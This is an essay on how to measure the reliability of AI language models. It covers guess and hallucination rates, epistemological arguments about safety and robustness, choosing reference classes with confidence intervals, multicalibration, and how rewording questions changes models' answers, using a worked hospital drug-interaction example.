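Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses on 59% of the others, it gives 29.5 wrong answers, so 63% of its answers are right. If it guesses on only 4% of them, it gives two wrong answers, and 96% are right. The accuracy is hypothetical, but Artificial Analysis reported both guess rates, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

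The same page gives a net score, the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, from which we can calculate figures that the page's summary leaves out. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a guess rate of 11%, so its accuracy is about 59%.

| Model | Questions answered right | Guess rate | Questions answered wrong | Share of given answers right |
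|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, guesses often | 50% | 59% | 29.5% | 63% |
| Invented, seldom guesses | 50% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 93% |

For every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and seventeen more wrong ones. A researcher who tests every suggestion anyway may prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who believes what they read without checking would do better with Carbon.

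A model's accuracy can also rise while its answers become slightly less trustworthy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the older version of the test, accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the guess rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. By the formula, the share of the models' answers that were right fell from about 75% to 74%.

A low guess rate doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. In August 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. If a model with that guess rate answered only 1% of all the questions correctly, about half of its answers would be wrong.

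Different testers also calculate "hallucination rate" over different sets of cases. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was 51%. Figures this far apart needn't conflict. If a model gets 92% of a set of questions right and guesses wrongly on 51% of the rest, only about 4% of all its responses are wrong.

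AA-Omniscience is also much harder than the questions people usually ask. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. For the current version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy to help distinguish between models, and most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Removing easy questions is sensible for ranking models, but it means that Fable 5.1's 76% is a success rate on deliberately difficult questions. Its rate on everyday questions would probably be higher.

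Even "the model" can be ambiguous. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and its scores on Artificial Analysis's overall index ran from 58 to 66 depending on the setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Anthropic's system for Fable 5 passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, including 9% of those on AA-Omniscience. The firm counted those answers in Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. The score that includes the older model's answers is the one that describes what customers get when their questions go through the same system.

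### Who should use the overall figure

Suppose a hospital visitor knows only the name of the nurse's model and its 90% score. The visitor asks it a question without knowing whether the model often gets that kind of question wrong. If visitors' questions are roughly like the test questions, 90% is the right rate to use, because the visitor has no information that would support a different one. Two such visitors who ask about different subjects should use the same figure, even though the model is much less reliable on one of those subjects.

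A buyer choosing a default model for the whole hospital also has reason to look at an overall figure, since the choice will affect every question the staff ask. But the mix of questions should match the hospital's. If the 500 drug-interaction questions were among the 10,000 in the overall test, the model got 8,600 of the other 9,500 right, or 90.5%. In a hospital where 40% of questions concern drug interactions, its expected success rate would be

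0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 90.5% = 86.3%.

The buyer should also ask what the model does when it can't answer correctly. The nurse's model answers every question about a rare pair, and out of 100 it gets 24 right and 76 wrong. A version that got the same 24 right but guessed on only 4% of the other 76 would give about three wrong answers. Its accuracy on rare pairs would still be 24%, but 89% of the answers it gave would be right. The nurse would get no answer about 73 of the pairs and would have to ask someone else, which is surely better than believing 76 wrong answers.

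The overall score is misleading for the nurse, who has a particular rare pair in mind, because rare pairs make up so little of the test. If the 100 rare pairs were among the 10,000 questions, a model that got all of them wrong would score 89.8% overall, and one that got all of them right would score 90.8%. The nurse's 90% is therefore compatible with almost any success rate on rare pairs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more generally that average accuracy reveals little about where a model fails. The obvious remedy is to break the results down by subject.

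### Reliable but unsafe

A more radical criticism is that even a very high overall score would not be enough. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it is very likely to be right, but argues that it is still unsafe, so nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting it.

Pritchard starts by asking what sort of trust is involved. Trusting a person to inform you requires at least that they believe what they tell you. Pritchard borrows Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned she didn't believe what she taught. Pritchard thinks generative AI doesn't understand its own words and so can't believe them, which leaves only the kind of trust we place in objects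 such as parachutes and cars.

On this account, that kind of trust requires safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is reliable but unsafe, and Pritchard says we shouldn't trust it. A car that barely starts each morning is untrustworthy for the same reason, even if its record is good.

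The lottery case applies the point to belief. You hold a ticket in a national lottery and conclude from the long odds that it has lost. Your belief is true, and your method would give a true belief nearly every time. Yet you don't know that you have lost, because you would have won if only a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, since such papers take great care to print the right numbers. If you still think the odds are enough, Pritchard suggests imagining that someone you know tears up your ticket just because of the long odds, without checking the result in a newspaper.

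When the odds of winning a lottery are one in ten million, the belief that a ticket has lost is more reliable than any AI model's answers. So if Pritchard is right, raising a model's overall score can't by itself make its answers a source of knowledge. Safety depends on how the errors arise. In Pritchard's view, a model gives true answers by default because its training rewarded imitating experts, but it is indifferent to truth and can easily produce a falsehood instead. His evidence is that models invent facts and sources, then usually withdraw them at once when a user objects, whereas a confused expert or a liar would be more likely to defend them.

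The parachute is a weaker example than the lottery. A 1% failure rate would kill one jumper in every hundred jumps, which is reason enough to refuse the parachute without any special idea of safety. Pritchard adds that skydivers carry a second parachute to make failure less easy, not because the first is unreliable. But the second parachute also improves reliability, since if each opens 99% of the time and they fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 jumps. In the lottery case, the odds are already so good that reliability can't explain our reluctance.

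Like Fricker's strict standard, Pritchard's conclusion concerns knowledge, not justification. A reliabilist could accept the argument and still say the nurse's belief is justified, just as the ticket holder's is. But the hospital may lose the right to stop investigating. Philosophers who think we should act only on what we know would see this as a serious loss. In medicine, however, people often have to act on probabilities, because waiting for knowledge can harm the patient too.

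The generality problem also arises here, because a belief is safe only if it could not easily have been false when formed *in this way*. Pritchard describes the newspaper reader's method narrowly, as relying on a respected newspaper for a lottery result. Believing whatever one sees in print would be a much less safe method. He describes the AI user's method broadly, as trusting generative AI, whatever the model or question. Some uses of AI might turn out to be safe if they were described as narrowly as the newspaper reader's method.

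The cause of the errors matters in the nurse's case, where the model is right about 18 of the 20 rare pairs it looks up. Suppose the other two answers are wrong because the database has misprints in those entries. If the entry for the nurse's pair is correct and the model copies it faithfully, the answer could not easily have been wrong. Now suppose the database is perfect but the model misreads one entry in ten at random. The nurse's correct answer could then easily have been wrong. The success rate is 90% in both cases, but an evaluator could tell them apart by repeating all 20 lookups several times and seeing whether the same two pairs always fail.

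Treating generative AI as one type also hides large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have guess rates of 59% and 4%, so it is hard to maintain that they are equally indifferent to whether their answers are true. Pritchard limits the conclusion to current generative AI and allows that developers could remove the faults that make it unsafe. A low guess rate doesn't prove that they have, because some of a model's right answers may be lucky guesses. But it suggests that we should assess safety model by model, and probably task by task. Even on the present argument, people can gain knowledge with the help of AI as long as they have some independent support for its answers.

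### The robustness condition

An earlier version of the argument, in Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), avoids judging all AI at once. It holds that we should trust an algorithm only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This requires the algorithm to be robust, meaning that it would still have been right if circumstances had been slightly different.

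The main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021, is a system that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The images of patients with Covid came from one collection and those of patients without it from another, and the system learned to recognize differences between the two, including the amount of space above patients' shoulders. The system could be reliable wherever that shortcut worked, but a correct diagnosis that depends on how the patient was standing is right partly by luck.

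Vandenburgh compares such a diagnosis to a legal puzzle. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but the figure has no connection to this crash in particular, and few people would punish the company because of it. Similarly, a diagnostic system can have a high success rate without using any information about the individual patient. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that tells everybody they are healthy is right 98% of the time.

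To test for safety, an evaluator changes the feature that matters and leaves the background alone. If a system correctly identifies a gull over water, the evaluator can put a warbler over the same water and see whether the system still reports a gull. Whether the background can make the system wrong matters more than whether the system uses the background at all. Vandenburgh shows this with a toy model that determines whether *x* is 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, the model uses *y* but *y* can never change its answer.

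Deciding which changes count as slight is harder. Moving a patient a few centimetres barely changes the situation, yet it alters most of the pixels in an x-ray. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the images would be identical even though the situations were very different. An evaluator therefore can't measure safety just by comparing a system's inputs.

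This also bears on the mistakes that tiny changes to a picture can cause. Pritchard takes them as a sign that AI systems don't really see what is in the picture. Vandenburgh anticipates this argument and replies that human eyesight has similar weaknesses, since someone could fool us by painting a mule to look like a zebra. Nobody concludes from this that visitors to an ordinary zoo don't know they are looking at zebras. Such tricks make a belief unsafe only where somebody is likely to try them.

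Safety therefore depends on where people use a system. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result. The same may be true of the nurse's model when it reports that a patient's two drugs are safe together. That report could easily have been false on a ward full of unusual prescriptions, but not on one where nearly everyone takes common pairs, even though the model's overall score is 90% on both wards.

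## Measuring by task and kind of case

The hospital could test the model on the task its nurses give it, and on the kinds of case within that task where the model might behave differently, instead of relying on an overall score. Narrowing the process type makes the test more relevant to the nurse's belief. But it also leaves fewer cases to count, and it gives sellers more chances to pick a type on which the model does well.

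### Defining the type before the test

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* defines a prediction task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a rule for scoring outputs against the truth. For the nurse's model, the inputs might be all pairs of drugs licensed in the country, and the outputs "safe", "unsafe" or a refusal to answer. The scoring rule might be agreement with a panel of pharmacists. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as an error, because deciding later could change the score by many points.

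Kinds of case also need definitions that people can apply before the answers are graded. A definition that people could apply only after grading would bring back types that are trivially 100% or 0% reliable. A pair of drugs could count as "rare" if fewer than fifty patients in the country took both last year, and anybody can apply that definition without knowing how the model answered. It is also fair to sort cases by whether the model looked the pair up, because the evaluator learns this after the model answers but before a pharmacist grades the answer.

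The evaluator then draws cases at random from everything the type covers. Pharmacists who write their own test questions tend to think of drug pairs they know, which are mostly common ones. The cases should also be independent of one another. If a hundred pairs all include the same blood thinner, and the model has learned something false about that drug, that one mistake may account for nearly all of its errors on them.

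The model got 24 of 100 rare pairs right, but another hundred pairs would probably have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows how far off the figure could easily be. For right-or-wrong data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

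where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. It leaves out the rates that would make the observed result surprising. If evaluators calculate intervals this way for many tests, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula with p̂ in place of p under the square root. For 18 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for error after only twenty cases, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which the simpler intervals contained the true rate less often than they should when the test was small.

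| Process type | Right answers | Reliability | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question put to the model | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |
| Drug-interaction questions | 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |
| Drug interactions, common pairs | 376 of 400 | 94% | 91% to 96% |
| Drug interactions, rare pairs | 24 of 100 | 24% | 17% to 33% |
| Rare pairs, log shows a database lookup | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
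| Rare pairs, no lookup | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 3% to 15% |

Both estimates are 90%, but the hospital knows the overall rate to within about a percentage point, while the rate for rare pairs with a lookup could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If the threshold for justified belief is 85%, the hospital can't yet tell whether the nurse's process meets it. If the model kept scoring 90%, the evaluator would need about 200 lookups to bring the bottom of the interval up to 85%. The model looks up one rare pair in five, so that would take about 1,000 rare pairs. One drug question in five is about a rare pair, so an evaluator who collected nurses' questions would need about 5,000 of them. Drawing rare pairs directly from prescribing records would reduce that to about 1,000.

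Twenty cases are still enough to show that the lookup matters, because the intervals with and without one are far apart. The nurse should therefore use the lookup figure rather than the 24%, even though the 24% comes from five times as many cases. Most of those cases were answers without a lookup, so they are weak evidence about an answer with one.

### When there are no results to count

Suppose the hospital connected the database last week and has no graded lookups at all. Computational reliabilism is meant to help in this position. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, and they list four sources of evidence that it is:

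- Verification and validation. Researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. They check whether models built in different ways give the same result. One team compared a simulation of individual Italians catching flu with another that modelled whole populations and the travel between them.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the same methods.
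- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require anyone who relies on a verification method to have some reason to trust it. They admit they can't say where the resulting chain of reasons ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator": an algorithm's technical performance, how well it incorporates scientific knowledge, and how it fares when scientists and others debate, test and replicate its results. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how an algorithm would usually perform over a suitable range of cases even if few of them have come up yet, so indicators can support a claim of reliability without a track record. The hospital could point out that pharmacists maintain the database,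 that engineers have checked that the model copies entries correctly, and that the same connection works well elsewhere.

Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to justify belief, because developers can manufacture it by choosing the data and settings. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a system to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that the result can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the system is, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that aren't part of the system.

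A process reliabilist can reach the same verdict, without deciding what criminality is, by considering the cases on which the system was tested. About two fifths of the photographs showed people whom the police wanted or a court had convicted, a far higher proportion than on any street. Suppose the system classified 95% of each group correctly, and 1% of people on a street were criminals. Among 10,000 passers-by, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

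The main objection to computational reliabilism is that its indicators don't determine how narrowly to define the task. Durán doesn't define the suitable range of cases. "Drug interactions" and "interactions between rarely combined drugs" both have clear inputs, outputs and scoring rules. Careful engineering and a good reputation count in favour of the model at both tasks, yet its success rate is 80% on the first and 24% on the second.

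Durán allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for diagnosing and treating cancer, had some success in the United States, although IBM's claims for it were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best diagnoses. But people learned how narrow the system's competence was from these results, not from indicators they had consulted beforehand.

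Indicators are more useful for suggesting where to divide a task. Evidence that pharmacists keep the database accurate is relevant only to answers that use the database. An evaluator therefore has a reason to separate answers that used a lookup from those that didn't before grading them, and can then test whether reliability differs between the two groups.

### What averages hide

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that an average can hide a system's failure on one group. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive labels for skin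 type.

The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but never more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The widest gap within a single system was 34.4 percentage points. The make-up of the older test sets helps explain how such a gap could go unnoticed. In one of them, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people pictured, so an error rate of 34.7% for that group would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. In the new set they made up 21.3%, so the same error rate would add 7.4 points.

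Raji and Buolamwini report in *Actionable Auditing* that within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, made many more errors, with rates as high as 31% for darker-skinned women, according to Communications of the ACM. The article notes that these results don't prove that the audit caused the improvements. They do show that developers could greatly reduce the gap, so the earlier errors weren't an unavoidable feature of the task.

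Estimates of a language model's reliability can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studies a program that estimates how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, is to be right. For computer-security questions where the program's estimate was between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers before choosing one, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't.

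Their percentages work out to 17 right answers out of 34 in the first case and 48 out of 53 in the second. The Wilson intervals are 34% to 66% and 80% to 96%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But Fedorova and colleagues chose this group to illustrate their point, and most groups probably don't divide so clearly.

### Many groups at once

If every way of dividing the cases might hide something, an evaluator could try to get the rates right for many groups at once instead of choosing one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea, called multicalibration, to prevent a kind of discrimination. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches how often people there repay, the bank's predictions are calibrated for the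 neighbourhood, but the residents who would almost certainly repay still lose out.

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group S and each predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. The full definition lets a small fraction of each group escape this requirement.

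The algorithm starts with any set of predictions and compares them with graded cases. It looks for a group in which answers with the same predicted chance of being right are right more or less often than predicted, by more than a set tolerance. It then moves the prediction for those answers to or toward their observed rate, and repeats the search until no such gap remains. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall, so the process must eventually stop.

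Suppose the hospital starts by predicting an 80% chance of a right answer for each of the 500 drug-interaction questions and chooses three overlapping groups: all the questions, the rare pairs, and the rare pairs with a lookup. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

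| Correction | Cases | Old prediction | New prediction | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | All 500 | None | 80% | 0.160 |
| 1 | 100 rare pairs | 80% | 24% | 0.097 |
| 2 | 20 rare pairs with a lookup | 24% | 90% | 0.080 |
| 3 | 400 questions still at 80%, all about common pairs | 80% | 94% | 0.064 |
| 4 | 80 rare pairs still at 24%, all without a lookup | 24% | 7.5% | 0.060 |

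Each step makes the correction that lowers the score most. A correction lowers the score by the share of cases corrected times the square of the gap, so the first lowers it by 0.2 × 0.56², or about 0.063. At the end, the prediction for the nurse's answer is 90%, while predictions still average 24% for rare pairs and 80% for all drug questions. One set of predictions matches all the rates that seemed to compete, and nobody had to choose one type as the relevant one.

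Someone still had to choose the collection of groups. If the hospital had left out the group with lookups, the algorithm would have stopped with a prediction of 24% for the nurse's answer. If the hospital had included both "rare pairs with a lookup" and "pairs that include a blood thinner", the predictions could be right on average for each group and still wrong for pairs that belong to both. The generality problem therefore remains, though it is easier in this form because a long list of groups is easier to defend than a single type.

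Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that make up at least a share γ of all cases. A computation of limited complexity must also be able to tell from a case's own data whether it belongs to a group. Beebe's rule for choosing a process type failed because it could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Multicalibration avoids this as long as nothing in the data available beforehand separates them. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who correctly predicts rain on 80% of days in one city and 20% in another. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days got a gloomier forecast than equally sunny days elsewhere, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

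The minimum size matters because small groups need so much data. Apart from constant factors, the number of graded cases that the paper's method needs is at most

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. So an evaluator can handle a long list of groups more easily than very small groups or very exact predictions.

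Developers already use multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to estimates of whether a language model's answer is right. When Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by how the model had reasoned as well as by topic, Brier scores fell by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. They warn that the graded cases must resemble the ones where people will use the predictions. Corrections based on trivia questions, for example, may be wrong for questions about politics.

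An evaluator may also miss groups of questions that nobody has named. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a program to place questions close together when a model's confidence is wrong in the same way on each. Averaging the errors in each neighbourhood then shows where the model is too confident or not confident enough. They tested twelve language models on four sets of questions and often found both problems within the same set, though some models' confidence was wrong in much the same way throughout.

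Their method also faces a version of the generality problem. The program could do well in training by putting each question in its own neighbourhood, where the "average" error is just the result for that question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prevent this by penalizing neighbourhoods that are too small and choosing the method's settings using separate questions. Their measure of similarity comes from the model's errors, unlike Buijsman's range of similar cases, so a salesman can't simply choose one that makes the model look reliable.

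### Why single cases escape

A patient would rather have a guarantee about the answer they receive than about a group of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as "by 10 to 15 points". The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if there are few young patients and the ranges are nearly always right for older ones.

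Statisticians had already proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% for each individual without assumptions about the data. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average for almost everyone. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% for every group containing at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if every failure fell within a single group of that size, at most 5% of its members would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Useful guarantees become possible when the doctor limits the guarantee to certain groups, such as patients who are similar by some chosen measure.

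Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a minimum average width for confidence intervals on the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an AI's answer is right. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and no question recurs exactly. An evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval for the chance that the next answer is right, without assuming anything about how questions are related. Barber's formula implies that the interval must be at least 75 percentage points wide on average, even after a million tests.

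The reason is that the evaluator sees each question only once. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly produces the same kind of record as a model that is certain to get a particular 90% of questions right and the rest wrong. Asking more questions doesn't distinguish the two. The evaluator can still estimate a model's average success rate precisely, but applying it to a single question requires an assumption, such as that similar questions have similar success rates. If the evaluator can put the same question to the model repeatedly, the theorem no longer applies in this form.

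This is a mathematical form of Goldman's worry about types with only one instance. However much testing evaluators do, they still have to group the nurse's answer with others, so it's reasonable to ask them to justify the grouping but not to ask for a guarantee that doesn't depend on one.

### Signs of a flattering type

The clearest warning sign is a boundary that makes sense only to someone who has seen the results. Suppose the model is right 24% of the time on every kind of rare drug pair. If an evaluator divides 100 pairs into twenty groups of five, perhaps by the drugs' initial letters, there is an 86% chance that at least one group will contain three or more right answers. A salesman could then advertise accuracy of at least 60% on that group. The Wilson interval for three out of five is very wide, but it still understates the problem because the formula assumes that nobody chose the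 group for its score.

A type that is too broad can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because good results on easy cases offset errors on hard ones. Sometimes the type's name covers much more than the test did. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a face-recognition system that reached 97.35% accuracy on a well-known set of celebrity photographs, in which an estimated 77.5% of the people were men and 83.5% were white. Calling this "accuracy at face recognition" may lead people to apply the figure to faces that the test hardly included. Similarly, a vendor who tested only common drug pairs could advertise 94% accuracy on "drug interactions".

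Readers also need to know what happened to the cases that a narrow type leaves out. "90% on rare pairs with a lookup" fairly describes the nurse's process, but a hospital that sees only this figure won't know that the model skips the lookup for four out of five rare pairs. If the vendor also gives the total for all rare pairs, the hospital can work out the rest. A vendor who reports the narrow figure but withholds the total may be concealing a problem.

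A hospital that is still suspicious can give the written definition of the type to someone with no stake in the result and ask them to draw new cases. If the earlier score came from choosing a lucky group of five, the new score will probably be close to 24%. If nobody outside the company can tell from the definition which cases belong, the hospital can't check the figure and shouldn't rely on it.

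## Measuring by question and wording

After defining which drug pairs count as rare, an evaluator must still decide how to word the questions about them. Most tests ask a model each question once, in the evaluator's words, while nurses type whatever comes to mind. The model answered the nurse's question correctly in six of ten equivalent wordings. An evaluator who tried only one of them would have recorded a success or a failure without learning that the result depended on the wording.

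### One inquiry, many formulations

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, call an underlying question an inquiry and each equivalent way of putting it a formulation. "Can I give these two drugs together?" and "Is it safe for a patient to take both of these drugs at once?" are formulations of one inquiry. "Do these two drugs interact?" is a different inquiry, because some interactions are harmless. The accessibility of an inquiry q is the probability that the model answers it correctly in a formulation f drawn at random from the reasonable ones:

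A(q) = Pr(the answer to f is right).

The model's instructions, tools and settings stay the same throughout. Nobody knows how often people use each wording, so Faghih and colleagues give equal weight to every wording on a list they have checked, and use the share answered correctly as their estimate. For the nurse's question, that is 6 of 10, or 0.6. With only ten wordings, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 31% to 83% if they were a random sample of the ways nurses ask. That whole range is below a threshold of 85%.

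Two further measures describe what happens when people ask the same thing k times in independently chosen wordings. Access@k is the probability that at least one answer is right, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them are. Both are averages over the inquiries in a test:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A(q))^k

Reliable@k = average of A(q)^k

For a single inquiry with an accessibility of 0.6, at least one of five wordings succeeds 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of the time, and all five succeed 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time. These figures assume the accessibility really is 0.6. Faghih and colleagues estimate these probabilities from a short list of wordings by counting the possible selections. There are 252 ways to choose five of the nurse's ten wordings, and only six avoid all four failures, so the estimate for five successes drops to 2.4%.

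Access@k suits a programmer who can run each suggestion and keep the one that works, while Reliable@k suits people who won't notice a wrong answer or who pass answers straight to another program. The nurse can't tell which of five conflicting answers is right, so the 99% is little help. Going with the majority of five yes-or-no answers would be right 68% of the time, only slightly better than asking once. If the accessibility were 0.4, the majority would be right 32% of the time.

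Average accessibility doesn't determine either measure. For example, two models can both average 0.6 over 100 questions if one answers 60 correctly in every wording and 40 wrongly in every wording, while the second has an accessibility of 0.6 on each question.

| Model | Average accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 60 inquiries however people ask | 60% | 60% | 60% |
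| Right 60% of the time on every inquiry | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Someone with a good way of checking answers should prefer the second model, and nearly everyone else the first.

### What happens when people reword the test

The same team had already shown how much an average can hide. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model rewrote each question several times, changing its structure or tone. The researchers discarded rewrites that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or that automatic checks found had changed its meaning. Human annotators compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with those checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the test. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that a model would not change its answer by chance.

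Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, both on the original wordings and by majority vote. The two scores matched because its result changed on 23% of the questions but the gains and losses cancelled out.

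Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, since the factual tests scored each response as right, wrong or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the same small model got only about 1% right in either count, but its result changed on 22% of the questions. Nearly all of those changes must have been of this kind. They still matter to someone who believes whatever the model says, because one wording gives that person a false belief and another doesn't.

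Results changed less often for stronger models. For GPT-4.1, the result changed on 14% of SimpleQA questions but only 3% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen-3. All the models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The October study covered 21 models, the newest being GPT-5.4 Mini, and added tests of general knowledge and software tool use. It also addressed the objection that a model might change its answer even when the wording stays the same. Four models answered each question in seven wordings, five times per wording, with random sampling on. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3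 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for its answers to differ.

An evaluator who repeats one wording will overestimate how reliable a model is for people who phrase the question differently. Asking each question in five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. It also raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points, because a new wording sometimes succeeds when the original keeps failing.

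Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. This is not very surprising, because for two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accessibility. If two models have exactly the same average, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other. The size of the differences is more informative. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 pairs, but a few were large. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

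### Newer models

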